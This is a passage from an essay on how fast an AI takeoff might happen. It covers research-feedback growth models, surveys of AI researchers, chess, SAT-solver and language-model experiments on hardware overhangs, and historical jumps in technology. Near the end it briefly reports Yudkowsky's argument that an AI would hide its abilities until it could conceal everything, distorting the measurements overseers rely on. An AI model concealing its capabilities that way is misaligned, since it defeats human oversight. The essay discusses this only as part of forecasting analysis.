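But as models grow, a unit of compute covers a smaller share of an important experiment. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model therefore counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models instead of units of compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number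 of large experiments rises with them.

Both results come from weak data. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This is especially damaging to the experiments model, because the number of large experiments then never changes in the data. The headcounts included operations and product staff, and many of the wages came from job adverts and salary websites. Adding the size of training runs also changed the simpler model's result, which should not have happened if that model described research correctly.

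Two reasonable descriptions of the same companies lead to opposite forecasts, so the study doesn't settle whether the need for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. AI could also change how much computing power research needs. If artificial researchers learned to predict how a method would work at full size from an experiment a thousandth as large, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their model but assume that it stays fixed.

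### When AI cannot do every research task

The simple growth equation assumes that AI does all research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides research into many tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute (efficiency) and reduces the share of tasks that AI can't do (capability).

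The distinction matters because the human tasks are a bottleneck. If research needs every task in fixed proportions and people still have to do half of them, AI that does the other half instantly makes research only twice as fast. If AI then becomes a hundred times more efficient but no more capable, research gets no faster. If it becomes capable enough to leave people only a twentieth of the tasks, research can go twenty times as fast.

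An AI developer could therefore see a huge fall in the cost of AI labour with very little acceleration, then a rapid acceleration as AI took over the last human tasks. A single value of *r* can't represent this, because it treats a doubling of efficiency and an equally valuable gain in capability as the same. But the 2026 model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training. It describes only when AI can replace human thinking, and the limits in Whitfill and Wu's model could apply as well.

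### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback as it is now instead of assuming full automation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. In their basic model, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps people to improve the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of these two effects. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raised capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raised the pace of improvement by 0.8 per cent, the loop would have a strength of 0.4.

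Past discoveries also make the next ones either easier or harder to make. The acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1. The parts of the loop multiply, so a weak connection anywhere, such as a shortage of human judgement, experiments, chips or data, weakens the whole loop.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into one score. They calculate that for progress to accelerate on its own, each one-point rise in the index would have to increase the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase that self-sustaining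 acceleration would require.

The feedback is therefore too weak to sustain itself on this estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has recently been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They call the calculation rough, and its main input is unreliable because engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them. AI progress can still be fast below the threshold, and it can accelerate for as long as companies keep adding chips and staff, as they are doing now.

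These results are compatible with Davidson's median of 1.2 for *r*, because his figure is for a future in which AI does all the research, while the 9 per cent is for AI that works alongside people. The loop could strengthen as AI takes over more tasks, or weaken if the remaining tasks turn out to need people or large experiments. Growth could also fall back below the threshold after crossing it, since the effects can change as AI improves.

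Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" abilities from "broad" ones. AI might become extremely good at improving measurable parts of AI research without getting much better at most other work. The feedback loop in those parts of the research would then accelerate without producing a takeoff in the ordinary sense, because AI would still not be far better than people at most things.

### The AI Futures Project's year and a half

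Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last often cover different stretches of the process. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures from the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the group estimates that AI would then take another 1.5 years to dominate top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, assuming development at full speed with no regulation to slow it down.

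The period overlaps with a takeoff as defined here but isn't the same. It begins when AI may still be worse than people at other parts of research, and it may end before AI far surpasses the best experts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a separate milestone for superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The whole takeoff could therefore last longer than a year and a half, and that figure doesn't show how quickly the last part would go.

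Gan's own model gives one possible shape for the period. It is meant for comparing ways to slow AI development and uses the group's judgements as inputs, so it is not independent evidence for them. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and, for the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. If quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the model's capability scale and only three to cover the second. The scale is arbitrary, so the halfway point has no special meaning, but people who judged the pace by the first year would badly underestimate how fast AI would improve later.

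The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts of when a takeoff will start. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In early 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given late 2029 as his median for the Automated Coder. An earlier start doesn't by itself make a takeoff shorter, though both could follow from a belief that AI is already speeding up research.

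### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts has asked a much larger group. Its 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Some of them rated an argument for an intelligence explosion. It said that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within less than five years. Respondents chose how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

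- 12 per cent said "quite likely";
- 17 per cent said "likely";
- 21 per cent said there was an "about even chance";
- 24 per cent said "unlikely";
- 26 per cent said "quite unlikely".

Respondents also answered questions that assumed high-level machine intelligence already existed, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. The median chance given for machines becoming vastly better than people at all professions was 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty.

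The survey drew 738 responses in 2022, and the median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being correct. The median probability of vastly better machines within thirty years rose to 60 per cent. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, a majority of those who rated the argument gave it at least an even chance. The survey divided its questions among the participants, so each question received far fewer answers than these totals.

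The answers show that many AI researchers take rapid acceleration seriously, but they provide little evidence about a takeoff of hours or days, because "less than five years" covers a takeoff of one afternoon as well as one of four and a half years. The two-year questions also measure from a late point, when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. By then, machines will already be far better at some tasks, and part of the takeoff may be over.

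Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 survey's median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automating every job requires employers to adopt the technology as well as developers to build it, but 69 years is a very long time to allow for adoption. Asking about the same milestone in different ways also moved the estimates by ten to fifteen years. Surveys this sensitive to wording can hardly show whether a takeoff would last one year or five.

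Forecasters of AGI also have no track record by which to judge them. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no completed forecasts to test its methods against, and that nobody independent has validated its most influential models. People with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree. The models at least let a reader find out why, by changing the value of *r* or σ and seeing how the forecast changes, whereas a survey respondent who answers "10 per cent" doesn't show how they reached that number.

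## Experiments that separate gains from software and gains from hardware

Growth models of a takeoff require an estimate of how fast software improves, and the computing overhang argument depends on better programs being able to do far more with existing computers. Researchers can get evidence on both from the history of software. They run a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one, and measure how much of the total improvement each change brings by itself. If the new program does well on the old computer, that computer could have done much more than anyone got out of it at the time.

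Programmers write for the machines of their own day, so a new chess program may beat an old one partly because it makes good use of computing power that the old program's developers never had. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate this effect from real improvement. He proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new one needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the old one gets more compute until it can compete.

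Suppose that the new program needs a hundredth of the compute in the first match, but the old one needs 10,000 times as much in the second. The software has then become a hundred times more efficient at the old program's level of play, which shows that the old hardware was underused. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from adaptation to bigger computers, so it isn't evidence that the old hardware was underused.

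### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

The LessWrong contributor hippke (2020) had already run something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, would play on slower machines, and compared it with Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips.

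The experiment simulated the old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. In 10,000 matches, Stockfish played older programs and these limited versions of itself, which gave an Elo rating for each speed. The experiment then used published benchmarks to convert the speeds into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS into calendar years. By hippke's estimate, the compute figures could be wrong by about 20 per cent and the dates by up to two years.

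On a 2019 computer, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, when its computing power was reduced to 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). Intel's 486DX4, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish and the programs of the time was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute. The gap was smaller on older 386 machines, because any program is limited by so little computation.

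Neural networks performed less well on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish needed about half as much compute to play equally well. Some networks may be too large for an old machine to run at all. If human-level AI needs recent chips with a lot of memory, as hippke suggested it might, the world's older computers would add nothing to the overhang.

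The simulation varied only the number of positions searched. Stockfish always had a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, though hippke thought correcting for this would shorten the ten-year gap by less than a year.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because the experiment assumes that someone in 1994 already had a program that took decades of work to develop. Christiano noted that chess programs contain knowledge that developers gained by having large computers play huge numbers of games or work out endgames exhaustively. A 486 could run a program that used this knowledge, but it could not have produced the knowledge in any reasonable time. The study therefore measures what 1994 hardware could have done with Stockfish, but not how likely anyone in 1994 was to write it.

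Chess had a large overhang, which also closed gradually as people improved the software one version at a time. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke estimated that Stockfish had gained about 700 rating points in eight years on unchanged hardware, which is fast but would hardly have surprised chess programmers.

### Why there is no fixed split

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports the reverse test, in which Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, ran on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. This put its rating at about 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium and 3,630 for Stockfish. Roughly 200 times as much compute closed only 23 per cent of the rating gap between the two programs.

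Hardware accounted for more of the progress in a comparison over eight years. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Desktop processors became about eight times faster over that period, enough to close half the gap in an independent rating list. Hardware's share is larger over a short period because extra compute has diminishing returns in chess. A doubling adds around 300 rating points on a very slow machine, but only about 30 after ten further doublings. Hardware therefore accounted for about half of the progress over 10 years and 22 per cent over 25, and hippke concluded that no single percentage would be a good answer.

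*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) shows another reason through an experiment on two real computers, one from 1999 and one from 2019. It tested SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long list of logical conditions true at the same time. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by three old solvers and three new ones.

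| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. New software alone solved 41 more problems and new hardware alone solved 27 more, but the two together solved 138 more, so about half the improvement appeared only when both changed.

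Software's share of the gain then depends on the order of the changes. It is 30 per cent if the software changes first and 80 per cent if the hardware does. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how much better programs would have helped someone with the 1999 computer. Counting solved problems is a crude measure, and the researchers warn that other problems or solvers might give different results. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect from Christiano's distinction if programmers had adapted the newer solvers to faster machines.

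### The calculation that would have taken 82 years

LessWrong's example of an overhang is a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. The example comes from a box in *Designing a Digital Future*, the President's Council report of 2010, which credits it to the mathematician Martin Grötschel. By his account, the problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. The report attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms, and LessWrong repeats this split correctly.

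The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, probably from a test described in Bixby's (2017) slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. In November 2002, Robert Bixby started the 1988 version of the commercial program CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, where it took 29.8 days to solve a planning problem with about 1.6 million variables. The 1997 version took an hour and a half on the same kind of machine, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years.

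If that is where the figure comes from, the software gain was measured and the hardware gain was estimated. But Bixby ran old software on a new computer, which corresponds to Christiano's second match. To show that people had underused the hardware of 1988, somebody would have to run the 2003 program on a 1988 machine, and a problem of this size probably would not have fit in its memory. The example is therefore weaker evidence for an overhang than its use on LessWrong suggests. It is also an extreme case. Across a broad set of similar problems, algorithms improved by a factor of about 3,300 from 1988 to 2004, and machines by about 1,600.

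Related problems in which some variables must be whole numbers provide a better example of a sudden gain. According to Bixby, software for these problems became about 1.8 times faster each year from 1991, apart from hardware improvements. These gains multiply to a factor of 1.3 million. He calculated that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine.

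The biggest single advance came in 1998, when a new version of CPLEX was more than ten times as fast as the previous one. Mathematicians had been publishing useful methods for about thirty years, but commercial programs had used almost none of them until the CPLEX developers added as many as they could at once. Customers got the speed-up on the computers they already had. At 1.8-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about four years of progress. Unused ideas did produce a sudden gain, but it was much smaller than a hard takeoff would need.

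### Estimates for language models

Researchers can measure gains in the algorithmic efficiency of language models by training models with each of two methods and comparing the results, or by estimating the trend from the published results of many past models.

Ho and colleagues took the second approach in 2024, using hundreds of language models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Ho's team found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or nearly tripled each year, and estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023. Spread evenly over eleven years, that total would be closer to 2.5-fold a year.

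More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) has estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier leading model. Developers who are catching up can copy the leader's methods and learn from its model's answers, so this figure may be a poor guide to how quickly the leader improves. It is more useful for judging how soon many developers could build something that only one can build now.

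All these figures depend on assumptions about how different models compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that relaxing some of them could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell from past results which caused the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

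### Gains that grow with the size of the computer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the factor of 22,000. They trained small language models, changed one part of the method at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their individual gains would have predicted 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

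Their explanation is that the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The main one was the change from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For each design, the researchers trained models of several sizes and fitted the results to

$$L - L_0 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *L*₀ is the error that no model can avoid, *C* is the training compute, and *A* is a constant. The exponent *α* measures how quickly extra compute reduces the error. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

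Because the exponents differ, no single number describes how much better the Transformer is. An LSTM needs more compute to reach the same error, and the ratio grows with the Transformer's own compute, *C*:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} \;\propto\; C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent, so they save about the same fraction of compute at any size.

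The other improvement that grew with scale was a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Earlier advice was to spend most of any increase on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that training data should grow as fast as model size. The trend among notable models gives a training compute of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for 2023. Extrapolated to that level, the results imply that the Transformer made training 352 times as efficient and that the new balance made it a further 3.7 times as efficient. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360 times. The two big changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiplications.

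Better algorithms helped small training runs much less. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is tiny by modern standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they give for hardware under Moore's law. With a 20-fold gain, a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP with 2023 methods matches one of 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP with 2012 methods. If the 22,000-fold gain had applied at every size, it would have matched one of 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

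This weakens the idea that a new algorithm would produce large gains on old hardware. Researchers given the Transformer in 2012 would have benefited much less than the usual estimates of progress imply, because they could do only small training runs. They might not even have recognised its value, since a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse than others at small scale and better at large scale. Developers may therefore need large computers to discover the best algorithms as well as to benefit from them.

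But the same result could make a breakthrough more abrupt for a company that already has an enormous cluster. Suppose a new design improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. If the largest training runs use a million times as much compute as they did when the Transformer appeared, the new design's advantage at that scale would be about 200 times as large as the Transformer's was then. Scale-dependent gains are therefore a good reason to doubt an overhang in old or small machines, but a weak reason to doubt one in the largest data centres.

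The figures for large runs are also very uncertain, though the finding that gains depend on scale is more secure. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the curves to runs with tens of thousands of times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort learning how to scale up Transformers.

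The measured trend in algorithmic efficiency also depends on the baseline. Suppose that developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year. Their methods would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Estimates of *r* based on past efficiency gains may therefore be too high for a future in which hardware stays fixed, because some of those gains came from the growth in hardware.

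Better training data may explain much of the remaining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They attribute most of the improvement to the data, although they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer datasets draw on the whole internet, and some developers train a separate model to predict which texts will be most useful. A small computer could train a model on a well-chosen selection of those texts, so better data could make old hardware more capable, which the Transformer mostly could not. But finding out which texts help takes many training runs, which would first have to be done on a larger computer.

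## How often other technologies have jumped

The tenfold improvement in CPLEX in 1998 equaled about four years of ordinary progress. Researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for much larger jumps to learn how surprising one would be in AI. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

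They collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching online for graphs with sudden rises, so the trends were not a random sample. They then looked for something measurable connected with each suggestion, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and dropped many for lack of data.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they converted a jump into years:

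$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms.

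The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth more. They called it robust if, in their judgement, the new value clearly departed from an established trend. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large, and only 14 of those were also robust.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes those 14 jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that works at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

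### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the effect of one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best figure rose from 0.5 to 2, doubling roughly every 500 years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years at the old pace. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of earlier progress. Other reasonable ways of estimating the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years.

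Nuclear weapons hardly lowered the cost of an explosion at first. In 2014 dollars, building an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones.

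Cost per ton is also a poor measure of military impact, since nuclear weapons are much easier to deliver than the same explosive power in ordinary bombs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the bombs built during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including the Manhattan Project, and that nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper by 1950. On that estimate, a 7,000-year jump in explosive power per kilogram came with a tenfold fall in cost per death over five years.

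Some of the other jumps had little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend, but it ran at a loss and its owners never filled its holds. The first transatlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. It worked for about a month, and it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than 1,400 words.

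AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths when penicillin arrived, though the drug had looked like an obvious candidate and syphilis was one of its most important early uses. Deaths fell a great deal around then, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. The previous treatment also seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant, so more patients probably completed their treatment.

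### What the base rate supports

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit for technology in general, because its researchers had searched for jumps. On average, each trend had one such jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress.

The LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged, mostly from reading their Wikipedia entries, that 12 of them had made a big jump. If a closer look confirmed a third of these as large and robust, the rate would be 8 per cent. The author rounded this to 10 per cent and estimated that a technology that has such a jump at all has a 1 per cent chance of it each year. For AI, the author raised the two figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent, admitting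 that the change had no principled method behind it. Over ten years, the chance of a jump is about 1 per cent with the original figures and about 5 per cent with those for AI.

These percentages are for one measure of progress. AI has many, and a leap in persuasion or programming could matter even if other abilities stayed on trend. If a hundred independent measures each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping in a given year, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one did. Real measures of AI aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but still well above one in a thousand.

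Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that an advance in a fast-moving field must be very large to count. Explosives improved so slowly that a tenfold gain would have counted as about 1,700 years of progress. If the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, a ten-year jump would be a 33,000-fold gain, and a hundred-year jump would multiply efficiency by a 46-digit number. An advance could therefore be far too small for AI Impacts to count but still large enough to catch people unprepared. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had no ten-year jumps, but the image trend had only two years of earlier data.

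The size of a jump also depends on which curve people expect. Royal Navy ships were growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size around the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. Growth models of self-improving AI produce the same kind of curve when *r* is above 1, so forecasters who expect different curves could disagree about whether an advance is a huge jump or roughly on schedule.

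Some jumps could have been predicted by tracking a different measure. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could compete for the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Long-range missiles also caused a jump, because a ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

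A jump may also signal that progress is about to speed up. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the highest temperature at which a superconductor worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987, and by 5.7 after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

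### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

The method can't detect an overhang that builds up while progress is stalled, because it subtracts the years that have passed. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then catches up overnight, the method counts the jump as zero years.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases of overhang. Each case had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend. Something the technology depended on also had to improve during the pause and drive the recovery, as better chips might for AI. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from the earlier AI Impacts study and from a database of 135 records of technological progress. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and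 later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and it didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before it stalled again. Heninger also noted that few people spend much money on this record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier.

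Optical cables and particle accelerators had slow periods followed by rapid ones, but Heninger excluded them because the delays were technical. One generation of optical cable needed three new features to work together before engineers could build it. American Prohibition was an outside ban, but he couldn't find comparable prices from before and after it, and people drank less afterwards than before. Regulators have never lifted the restrictions on nuclear power, so he looked at what its supporters expect. They hope for a tenfold fall in construction costs if the rules are relaxed, whereas continuing the 1960s trend would make reactors about a million times cheaper.

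Heninger knew of no good example of an overhang in another technology. He still thought an overhang after an AI pause was plausible, but not the most likely outcome.

Readers challenged this in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. One said that all of Heninger's examples looked like good examples of overhangs. Another thought nuclear power had a "design overhang", because engineers had developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone had built. If the rules were loosened, this reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt itself, then faster. Heninger replied that his examples resembled overhangs but differed in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like an overhang.

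A third reader suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The Washington Naval Conference had nearly stopped battleship construction, while aircraft kept improving. After the United States entered the Second World War, its carrier fleet grew about eightfold by this reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight. Heninger found signs of an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. He then learned that some of the data were wrong by a factor of ten. The war is also a simpler explanation for the growth, since the United States would have built many ships to fight Japan with or without an overhang.

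I think the readers' strongest point is that governments have rarely paused a technology and then fully allowed it again. Few of the many graphs Heninger searched contained a real test, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. AI also depends unusually heavily on hardware that other people keep improving, as an earlier commenter on the AI Impacts blog argued.

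His criteria also leave out the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described, in which nobody imposes a pause and the software arrives late. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to that kind of overhang. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the United States began building them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible, so they were probably already worth building when physicists discovered how. Industry had the necessary resources before anyone had the idea. This is one suggestive case, and turning the idea into a bomb still took an enormous project.

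### Whether the record applies to AI

Hanson and Christiano both use the history of technology as a guide to AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered that people have no experience of recursive self-improvement. They can't read their own source code or test changes on copies of themselves. One of Heninger's readers made the same point by saying that "faster planes don't invent their successors".

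This answer still allows that AI could improve extremely quickly once it does the research, since progress can be that fast without a single large jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. A low rate of past jumps is no evidence against such a takeoff, because every trend in the record came from human inventors. *A prior for technological discontinuities* acknowledges that its rates might apply only while people do the research.

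The same answer leaves Yudkowsky without a historical example of the runaway. As Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Yudkowsky compares it to the start of a chain reaction in a nuclear pile. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power can't serve as an example because it had a different cause, which is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

The record of past technologies still applies to how AI reaches the point where it can do AI research, because people have done most of that research so far, though AI now does a growing share. If a hard takeoff needs one insight to turn a mediocre AI into one that can redesign itself, it needs the kind of jump that AI Impacts counted, and such jumps are uncommon. The record is also relevant to whether AI would leap ahead after a pause, since people would still do much of the research once development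 resumed.

Yudkowsky's reply is that small improvements can have sudden effects when they cross a threshold. He argued that an AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything. The first transatlantic flight shows that such thresholds exist. But anyone could have followed the range of aeroplanes from year to year, whereas an AI concealing its abilities would distort the measurements that might have warned people.

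## What AI progress since 2020 shows

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Two months later, in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones (2020) worried that companies could already build something far more powerful, because they had spent so little of what they could afford. This is the clearest prediction anyone has based on an overhang, which here meant room for larger training runs.

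Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and about as much on capital projects. Spending $1 billion on a project a hundred times the size of GPT-3 looked entirely plausible next to those budgets. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt several companies to start projects of that size, "with timelines measured in months".

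### A surplus of money

No company announced such a model within months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3 by Epoch AI's estimate. Google's Gemini Ultra probably passed the hundredfold mark in December 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, four years after Jones's essay, and reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, about 120 times as much as GPT-3 took.

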